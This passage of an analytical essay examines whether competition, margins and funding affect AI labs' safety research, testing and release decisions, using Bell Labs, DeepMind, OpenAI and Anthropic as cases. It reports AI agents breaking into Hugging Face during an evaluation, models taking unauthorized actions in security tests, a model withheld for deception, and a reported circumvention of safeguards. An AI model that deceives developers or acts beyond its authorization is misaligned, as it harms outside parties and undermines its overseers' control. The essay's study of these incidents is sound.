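*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines both views in one model. Tough competition makes evenly matched firms innovate more, because getting ahead lets them escape it, but it makes firms that have fallen behind innovate less, because catching up would earn them little profit. Where competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to get ahead, so many industries stay level and a bit more competition increases innovation. Where competition is strong, one firm soon gets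 ahead, so more industries have a leader and a follower with little reason to catch up. Innovation therefore rises with competition at first and then falls, in an inverted U. British firms' patents in the United States followed this pattern. The model also implies that firms may innovate more under pressure from debt, especially where competition is weak, so spare cash alone may not produce much research.

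Many patents cover small improvements that pay off quickly, so this evidence shows little about ten-year projects. It also doesn't show what firms will work on. Under this theory, three nearly level AI labs should innovate hard, but they would work on whatever puts them ahead of each other, which includes safety research only where customers will pay for it.

### How telephone bills paid for Bell Labs

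For much of the twentieth century, AT&T's Bell System ran about four-fifths of American telephones. AT&T and its manufacturing company, Western Electric, set up Bell Labs in 1925. The system's local telephone companies paid AT&T a small percentage of their revenue, part of which went to basic research. Western Electric paid to develop particular equipment and recovered the money in the prices it charged those companies. Regulators generally let the local companies count both payments as costs when setting telephone rates, so customers paid for the research in their monthly bills.

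AT&T's research funding was closer to a small tax on telephone calls than to monopoly profit. If AT&T had cut its research, regulators could in principle have lowered its rates, so shareholders had little to gain from a cut. An AI lab with a 40% margin, by contrast, can spend its profit however it chooses.

AT&T also had a use for the results, since a more reliable switch would save it money across the whole network for decades. The search for a replacement for fragile vacuum tubes led John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley to the transistor in 1947. Claude Shannon published the mathematical theory of information the next year. Bell researchers went on to build the first practical silicon solar cell and the Unix operating system.

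In the 1930s the Bell Labs engineer Clarence Hickman built an answering machine that recorded messages magnetically, but AT&T kept it off the market. According to the historian Mark Clark, who pieced the story together decades later, managers feared that people would use the telephone less if it could record what they said. A dominant AI lab might have a similar reason to shelve a safety finding that would make customers use its models less.

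In 1949 the US government sued AT&T for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The 1956 settlement left the company intact but made it license all its existing patents without royalties. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimate that this increased later inventions building on Bell patents by 17%, mainly through young and small companies. In the version published in 2020, they compare Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other firms and find a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications. An inventor of telephone equipment could now use Bell's patents for free but still had to sell to Bell's local companies, which bought mostly from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary.

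AT&T's monopoly paid for the research, and other industries benefited more from it once the government forced AT&T to share it. Similarly, an AI lab that keeps its safety methods secret to protect its lead could fund excellent work and still leave every other lab as dangerous as before.

### How the labs shrank

The government sued again in 1974, and in 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. It kept most of Bell Labs but lost the fee that had supported basic research, and it faced rivals in long-distance calling. AT&T moved the labs toward work its businesses could use sooner, then spun off its equipment business in 1996 as Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs with it. Lucent made deep cuts when the telecommunications boom collapsed around 2001, and in 2008 its successor, Alcatel-Lucent, withdrew from basic physics. Losing the monopoly probably contributed a great deal to this slow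 decline, but it can't be the only cause, since the withdrawal from basic physics came 24 years after the breakup.

Firms that were never broken up also cut back on research. AT&T, Du Pont, IBM and Xerox once had labs that worked on every step from discovery to product, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2019). In his introduction to a study of this decline, the management scholar Olivier Chatain dates the fall in corporate spending on science to the early 1980s.

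One likely reason is that rivals got better at using a firm's discoveries. A research summary from the NBER, an American network of economists, charts how often patents cite companies' science. By 2015, citations by rivals had grown about tenfold, while citations by the company that did the science had grown about fivefold. In the example above, greater use by rivals cuts a program's value from $386 million to $193 million or less.

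Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* that universities and small firms have not fully replaced the corporate labs. University research often isn't in a form that companies can easily turn into products, and small firms can't combine as many disciplines on the same scale. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, a later paper by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, finds that patents draw less on novel science than they used to, and that this decline is associated with large firms' withdrawal from science. But fields that venture-backed startups entered did better. Investors can evidently replace some of the lost money, at least where they expect a product.

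Xerox used its profits from a near-monopoly in copiers to open the Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC, in 1970. Within a few years, researchers there had built a personal computer with windows and a mouse, the Ethernet network and the laser printer. Xerox profited from the laser printer, but other companies made most of the money from the rest. For safety research, having other companies use the results would be close to ideal, since the point is for every lab to adopt them, but a company that has learned from Xerox's experience may not want to pay for such research.

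### What Google paid for DeepMind

DeepMind is the nearest thing to Bell Labs in AI. Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million and supported it with profits from advertising. DeepMind lost £302 million in 2017 and £470 million in 2018, according to City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. Staff alone cost £400 million in 2018, nearly four times its revenue, and it owed £883 million to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It lost money again in 2019, and Google waived a £1.1 billion loan, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020). DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*.

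| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | £103 million | −£470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | −£477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | £44 million |
| 2021 | £1,365 million | £102 million |
| 2022 | £1,081 million | £61 million |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | £113 million |

DeepMind's later accounts describe its revenue as payment for research and development from other companies in the same group, so whether it makes a profit depends on what Google chooses to pay. Its 2020 profit did not come from new outside customers. Its expenses better indicate how much support it receives. They were £1,391 million in 2023 and £1,114 million in 2024, though the accounts attribute the fall to lower charges from other group companies, so it may not mean less research.

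DeepMind lost £1.25 billion from 2017 to 2019. A startup with those losses would have needed very patient investors. During those years DeepMind worked on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, for which two of its researchers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It also employed some of the early AI safety researchers. This is good evidence that profits from a protected business can fund research with no near-term product.

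Google's support for DeepMind was less secure than the funding Bell Labs had. In the filing for 2019, Google committed to fund DeepMind for at least another year. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google combined DeepMind's teams with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to "accelerate progress" in AI, according to the accounts. Google was still enormously profitable, but it now had a rival, and that seems to have been enough to push its long-term lab toward competing.

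### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. By May 2024 both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, reassigning about 25 people.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

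The promise was also vague, as one of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. It was also smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI based the percentage on the computing power it had in July 2023. If the team received 5% of that amount each year while OpenAI's total computing power doubled annually, its share of the total would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

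OpenAI had a long lead at the time. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no rival clearly matched it until early 2024. But it was not making money, and chips were scarce. OpenAI did have some chips, which its executives preferred to use for other things, though a richer OpenAI might have approved the requests. Several of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. One source said the trouble had started earlier.

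A percentage fee funded Bell's basic research, whereas the Superalignment team had to win approval for its resources again every quarter. Staff are even harder to commit in advance than chips, because researchers can leave. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024, including cofounder John Schulman.

### What labs disclose about safety spending

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026 that labs publish how they divide their computing power. The best current figure for safety's share also comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development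 used half of the company's total computing power, safety work would have used 3% of the total.

The 6% covers one week at one company, by its own count. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so the 6% understates the safety effort if safety has a larger share of the staff than of the computing power. For example, Anthropic needs people to help monitor its own AI agents. Automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. Hiring more reviewers would add to the safety effort but hardly change its share of computing power.

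In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). This figure is unrelated to the 20% from 2023. OpenAI didn't say how much of its computing it now monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the added cost as a share of the total. It said it would not pass the cost on to customers, though it doesn't expect to make a profit before 2030. OpenAI took on this considerable expense while it was unprofitable and had close rivals, and the incident seems to have persuaded it to do so when its long lead in 2023 had not.

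Comparing labs would require common definitions and someone to check the numbers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job it runs, with the number of chip-hours used, and publish audited figures for the share of computing power that each type of work uses. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20%. They think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Someone would still have to decide what counts as safety work, because some of it is also ordinary product work.

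### Where the next dollar goes

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026) states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors may therefore legally spend on safety at the expense of profit, but they are not required to spend any set amount.

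Anthropic also has the money for long-term research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. In the first half of the year, it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. In the third quarter, it had an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, or 11% of its $16.8 billion revenue. One percent of its cash would pay for about 650 more safety researchers for a year at $2 million each, including computing.

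Other uses compete for that cash. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times what it has in the bank. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic also considers AI that builds better AI essential to its business, because it would lose to its rivals without such AI. A manager who believes that will find it hard to move chips from capability research to safety. According to Epoch AI, growth in revenue and funding has so far let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world's total has grown, although much of that power serves customers instead of training new models.

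If Alder, the invented lab with a six-month lead, gets an extra $1 billion for research and still spends 6% on safety, $60 million goes to safety and $940 million to everything else, including work that makes its models more powerful. Alder ends up safer only if the added safety research reduces danger more than the other work increases it. More profit clearly helps only if the safety share also rises, or if the extra money goes to owners and doesn't speed up the next model.

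A monopoly could raise that share, because a lab with no rivals owns all the models that its safety research would protect and so gets more of the benefit than one lab among five. It would still have no financial reason to count the harm to outsiders.

### Investors and donors as substitutes

Labs can also pay for research with investors' money. Anthropic's cash came almost entirely from investors, and OpenAI is paying for its monitoring years before it expects a profit. Investors will fund safety work if they think it protects their stake or if they knew about it when they invested. They are less likely to keep paying if a rival starts to pull ahead, and a lab that has to raise money every year must keep them happy. DeepMind avoided this pressure because Google's advertising business funded it.

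Donations come with fewer such demands but raise much less money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges but, by its own later account, collected around $135 million. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm because donations could not cover the much larger computing costs of frontier models.

Donations can pay for people who study the models. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that rely largely on donations, helped OpenAI assess its models' behavior after the Hugging Face break-in, The Next Web reports. This work needs salaries and a moderate amount of computing, and it doesn't stop when a lab has a bad quarter. Its main limit is access, because outside researchers can study an unreleased model only if the lab lets them.

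## How price and release pressure affect safety work

Competition puts more pressure on testing just before a release than on long-term research, because every extra week of testing keeps a finished product off the market. People who worry about commoditization usually expect cheaper models that do much the same work to force the leading labs to cut prices, leaving them less money after serving customers. They also expect customers who can switch easily to leave sooner when a lab falls behind, so a delay loses more sales. They fear that the lab will then shorten its tests or cut its safety staff. The evidence is better for the early steps in this sequence than for the later ones.

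### Falling prices and thinner margins

In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a fixed level of AI performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, costs half as much per unit of text as Claude Opus 5.5.

Some large customers have already switched. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relies on the Chinese model Qwen because it is "fast and cheap", according to a letter to Airbnb from the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026). *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) reports that the committees wrote to the delivery company DoorDash in July that American firms may choose such models for their capabilities, lower costs and easier customization. In November,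 the committees' chairs reported that startups and large companies were adopting them for much the same reasons. These examples don't show how much revenue the leading labs have lost.

A lab can cut its prices without thinning its margin if its costs fall too. Suppose a lab collects $10 billion from customers and spends $6 billion serving them. If competition forces its prices down by 20% and nothing else changes, it has $2 billion left instead of $4 billion. If the cost of serving customers also falls by 20%, it keeps $3.2 billion and its margin stays at 40%. Better chips and more efficient models lower costs as well as prices, and lower prices can attract new customers. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 despite its cheaper rivals, so lower prices may not lead to thinner margins for the strongest labs.

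A lab with healthy margins can still feel pressure to hurry. In September, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, Mills (2026) wrote in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that they had to keep improving their models to justify their valuations, and that they also had to keep customers from moving to open-weight models.

### Frequent releases and shorter tests

Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, about one every 16 days. At that pace, a rival would release eleven models while a lab spent six months testing one. Outsiders can only guess how many customers the lab would lose by waiting.

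OpenAI has adapted its testing to more frequent releases. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a growing set of automated tests that could keep up, along with occasional deeper checks by experts. OpenAI attributed the faster pace to new technical methods that let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

Sources gave the Financial Times another reason that same month, saying that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, but gave testers only days for its new model o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Citing eight people familiar with the matter, the newspaper found that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety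 testing* (2025).

The complaints also concerned which models were tested. OpenAI had promised to train special versions of its models to see whether someone could adapt them for misuse, such as making biological weapons, but it had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers sometimes examined an unfinished version of a model, which a former employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

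Automation could explain much of the drop in testing time from months to days, and OpenAI also had more testing experience by 2025. But automation doesn't explain why testers felt short of resources or why OpenAI didn't run some of the tests it had promised. Rivals' releases are a plausible cause, and none of these accounts mentions falling prices. The comparison also fits the idea that a lead gives a lab more time to test, since OpenAI had no close rival when it released GPT-4, but it covers only two models at one company.

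The evidence for cuts to safety staff is weaker. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this streamlining before a sale of shares. OpenAI later denied that it had disbanded the team and said that research leaders for each area of risk report to its head of safety. Even the newspaper's account describes a reorganization rather than a staff cut, since nobody appears to have lost a job.

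### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A model counts as dangerous if, for example, it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and share information showing that they are stricter.

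A lab well behind OpenAI could trigger this clause, as long as its model was capable enough to be dangerous. Neither price nor a rival's lead triggers it. If safeguards could be scored, and OpenAI's scored 80 and a careless rival's 20, the clause might let OpenAI go down to 21, so the least careful lab would set OpenAI's minimum.

The reasoning behind the clause is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who can already get help from one unprotected model gains little from a second, but a rival's badly controlled model does not reduce the risk that OpenAI's own model will act against its developers' wishes.

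Rivals can also affect a decision without the clause. Under the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group is to consider the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, this time for reasons that had little to do with competition. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of danger in cybersecurity. The 2025 version required OpenAI to stop developing a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed some of its training and introduced stricter isolation and monitoring. It said these changes were very costly and delayed its research.

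OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). He therefore raised rivals as another source of danger rather than a reason to relax. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

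Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of competition weakening a promise. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the main justification as a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down.

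According to Time magazine, Anthropic did promise in the new version to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This promise makes restraint depend on having a lead. The top labs are only weeks apart, so the condition may seldom be met, and Anthropic's own leaders decide whether it is.

Falling prices probably did not cause the change, because Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. In earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic had also warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework. It is easy to amend, and its changelog lists four more revisions by July 8.

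### When customers pay for safety

Competition can also make companies more careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, described both effects in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company that sells unsafe products can lose customers and its reputation, pay damages, or bring stricter regulation on its industry. So even a company that cares only about profit has a reason to be careful, provided buyers can judge how safe its products are and the company plans far enough ahead.

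But if being first brings large rewards, companies trade safety for speed, as in the race models. Askell and colleagues think drug companies avoid this mainly because regulation, lawsuits and customers make them pay for more of the harm they cause.

Being first is not always an advantage, since later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Commoditization could therefore reduce the pressure to hurry by shrinking the reward for being first. A lasting lead also gives the leader less reason to trade safety for speed, but a company that could keep every competitor out would lose some of its market incentive to be careful.

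Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much safety business customers will pay for. One AI provider sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its model in a customer service chatbot. The chatbot sometimes makes mistakes, for example by giving bad legal advice about a cancellation, and these cost the agency money. The provider and the agencies can both reduce mistakes by collecting safety training data. An agency's cost per sale is

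a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here k is the agency's own safety data and n is the provider's data, which helps every agency. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data suits the agencies' work, and β measures how quickly mistakes become rarer as data grows. The cost of mistakes rises with b, and a is the cost that no amount of data can remove.

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take sales from the others. Those sales benefit the agency but not the industry as a whole, so competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to a market of fixed size with β = 1 and moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), assuming that the agencies do at least some of the safety work themselves.

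| Competing agencies | Safety data behind each chatbot (two agencies = 100) | Amount that would maximize industry profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

As more agencies compete, their safety investment exceeds the industry's ideal by a wider margin, but each agency invests less because it has fewer sales to protect. With enough agencies, the provider may find it worthwhile to do all the safety work itself, and total safety investment can rise again.

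The provider may invest too little because it has to share the benefit. If ρ = 0.5, each agency pays a fixed subscription, and the two sides split the gains from their deal equally, the provider collects only about a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profit. The agencies make up the difference, each at its own expense.

Cheaper substitutes can reduce a provider's earnings without reducing this incentive to improve safety. Suppose a model is worth $100 to a customer who could otherwise use an open-weight model worth $60. If the customer and provider split the $40 gain equally, the provider earns $20. A safety improvement worth $10 to the customer would raise that to $25. If an open model worth $80 comes out, the provider earns only $10 without the improvement, but the improvement still adds $5.

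Tsoy reaches a similar result when extending the model to rival providers and open-weight models. Competition lowers the provider's fees without changing how much it invests in safety. A price cut therefore leaves a lab with the same reason to invest in safety but less money to do it with. If customers could switch without any difficulty, however, providers would undercut one another until they earned nothing and left the market. Customers that move to an open-weight model may also be less safe, because they no longer benefit from the provider's safety work.

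### Harm to people who are not customers

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, and the companies in it respond only to mistakes that cost them money. Suppose a lab could spend $10 million on a safeguard that prevents $15 million of harm to its customers. Customers who know about the benefit might pay enough to cover the cost. If the safeguard instead prevents $2 million of harm to customers and $100 million of harm to everyone else, customers would pay at most $2 million for it, however strongly labs compete for them.

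Some safety work protects both customers and other people. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the people in the cars. Keeping an AI agent within its authorized task also protects both groups, since an agent that exceeds it may damage a customer's files or attack a stranger's computers. But hardly any customer needs safeguards against biological weapons, and these safeguards annoy researchers whose legitimate questions the model refuses to answer.

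Buyers also have trouble judging rare dangers. They soon notice if a model gives wrong answers or leaks data, but they cannot easily tell whether it would deceive its developers or help with an attack. Lawsuits help only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. For this reason, Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little attention to the largest disasters.

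Labs do sometimes respond when they harm outsiders. OpenAI made expensive changes after its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, even though the agents were not working for a customer. But the break-in was public and easy to trace to OpenAI, and the next serious harm may not be.

### Profits and accidents at airlines

Airlines provide a test of whether financial pressure makes companies less safe. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among the smaller airlines.

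That period included 1978, when the US government stopped controlling fares and routes and competition increased. Air travel still kept getting safer, as Rose noted in a 1992 review. Financially weak airlines were riskier than strong ones, but better aircraft and continued safety regulation probably outweighed any effect of lower profits.

Peter Madsen's *Perils and Profits* (2013) found that accidents were most likely at airlines close to their profit targets. Such an airline can sometimes meet its target by saving a little on safety, while one far below its target has less to gain. If the same is true of AI, a lab that has just gone public and is close to its profit forecast could be under more pressure to cut safety spending than one that is losing billions.

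Airlines have stronger reasons than AI labs to stay safe when money is short. A crash kills their own customers, inspectors enforce minimum standards, and investigators publish the causes of accidents. The link between profits and safety could therefore be stronger for AI labs, but nobody can yet repeat Rose's study on them. Only a few companies build frontier models, they disclose little about their safety spending, and there is no official count of accidents.

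The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, warns that competition can lead developers to put less into managing risks. It also finds little evidence on how well most safety measures work in practice, so even a well-documented cut in testing time would not show how much more dangerous a model had become.

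## What leading labs have held back, and why

Labs under competitive pressure have sometimes shortened their tests, but they have also held back models they could have sold. If a lead makes restraint possible, the labs with the largest leads should delay releases the longest. The table lists the best-documented cases.

| Case | Lab's position | What it held back, and for how long | Stated reason | What ended it | Known cost |
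| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's chatbot LaMDA, 2021–23 | Strong in research, dominant in search | Open public access, 22 months | Errors could damage its reputation | ChatGPT's success | First place in chatbots |
| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022–23 | Ahead of public models, with no product | Release, most of a year | To avoid speeding up AI progress | Public models got closer | The chance to be first |
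| OpenAI's GPT-4, 2022–23 | No close rival | Release, six months | Testing and safety training | Testing finished | Apparently little |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Probably ahead | General release, nine weeks | Skill at attacking software | New safeguards | Lost sales, amount unknown |
| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | Behind Anthropic in revenue, with large losses | Some training, two weeks; its largest planned run, longer | Safeguards had to catch up | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Research delays and more computing |
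| Anthropic's training, August 2026 | Ahead of OpenAI in revenue | Higher-risk training, several weeks | Time to add monitoring | New monitoring, for most of it | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Close to its two main rivals | The model, for good | Deception and unauthorized actions | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in November | One planned release |

### Three delays before the chatbot boom

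Google announced its language model LaMDA in May 2021 but gave the public only limited access. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google's managers told staff that the company had to be more careful than a small startup because mistakes would hurt its reputation more, CNBC reported. Google then rushed to release its own chatbot, Bard. In February 2023, after an advertisement showed Bard making a factual error, the company's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

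Google also had a commercial reason to wait. A chatbot that answers questions directly could replace searches, which carry Google's advertisements. Kenneth Arrow's argument that a monopolist gains little from replacing its own product would also explain the delay, so Google's caution is weak evidence that a lead makes a company careful about safety.

Anthropic's decision is easier to connect with safety. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It was wary of speeding up AI progress by showing what was possible, and it began to release Claude once the gap between its model and public ones had narrowed. The lead was part of the reason to wait, since releasing a model far ahead of everyone else's would have given rivals more to try to match, and that reason weakened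 as they came closer.

OpenAI could spend six months testing GPT-4 because no rival was close and it had something else to sell. During those months it launched ChatGPT with an older model, which started the commercial race while OpenAI was doing its most careful testing up to then.

Google and Anthropic both waited to release a chatbot and gave up a chance to lead the market. Both had public chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

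### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, announced that the company would not make the model, its most capable, generally available. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic had been using it internally since February 24, after a 24-hour review to check that it was unlikely to damage the company's own systems. According to a footnote, Anthropic's safety policy did not require the limited release.

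*Claude Mythos*, on the blog thezvi, points out that Anthropic's model of that name was the first since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a lab initially kept from the public altogether. OpenAI had been unsure what GPT-2 might do, whereas Anthropic had found specific dangers in testing Mythos.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations that could use it to repair software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, these included eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and Anthropic's rival Google, and more than 40 others. Anthropic also set aside up to $100 million in free use. While expanding the program, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

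The hold ended on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 passed risky requests in areas such as hacking and biology to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it was more confident in its safeguards.

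This is the best example of a lab using its lead to delay a release. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 still beat OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models on every benchmark when it came out, so the company kept first place despite the nine-week hold. It also had other models to sell. Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter, which included the entire hold, while OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

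Some observers doubted that safety was the only motive. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports suspicions that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone who would want Mythos. Anthropic replied that its motive was purely safety. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that it doesn't matter whether Mythos was a major security threat, because a later model will be. It adds that a limited release also made business sense, because it saved scarce chips and made the model harder to copy. Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which the labs could use to train cheaper models.

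A shortage of chips probably made it easier for Anthropic to turn away nearly every customer in April, but the shortage did not require going that far. A lab that is only short of chips can raise its prices, as Anthropic did in June when it charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models. Preventing copying is harder to rule out as a motive, because having fewer users would reduce both the risk of attacks and the opportunities to copy the model.

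The government caused the next interruption when, within days of the release, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected users. To comply, Anthropic had to shut off both models for every customer. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes the company's explanation that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The models became available again on July 1, after 19 days, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Because the government imposed this delay, it doesn't show how a market lead affects a lab's willingness to hold back.

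### Whether to pause in August

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused a serious security incident at another company. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had taken unauthorized actions during security tests. The two labs at first drew different conclusions in public.

On August 14, Anthropic published a risk report raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". But Anthropic argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

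The pause stopped only some of OpenAI's work. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold after the two weeks but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. It moved safety work into its more secure computing environments first, while many other jobs involving its upcoming model, Astra, waited. Fortune (2026) reports that research in other areas and work on products continued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to launch new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

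OpenAI announced the broader pause despite large losses, which complicates the claim that restraint requires a strong market position. 刘 cites reports that its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and that some investors were disappointed by how far its revenue trailed Anthropic's. OpenAI could still pause because it had investors' money and the pause lasted only two weeks. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million. At its second-quarter rate, OpenAI lost $15 million in under three hours. The delayed training and extra monitoring must have cost far more, but OpenAI has not published a total.

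The disagreement was smaller than it looked. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it too had paused some work after the incidents. It had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the time of the post. Some of these pauses had probably begun before August 14, so the company may have been pausing part of its training while arguing that it needed no general pause.

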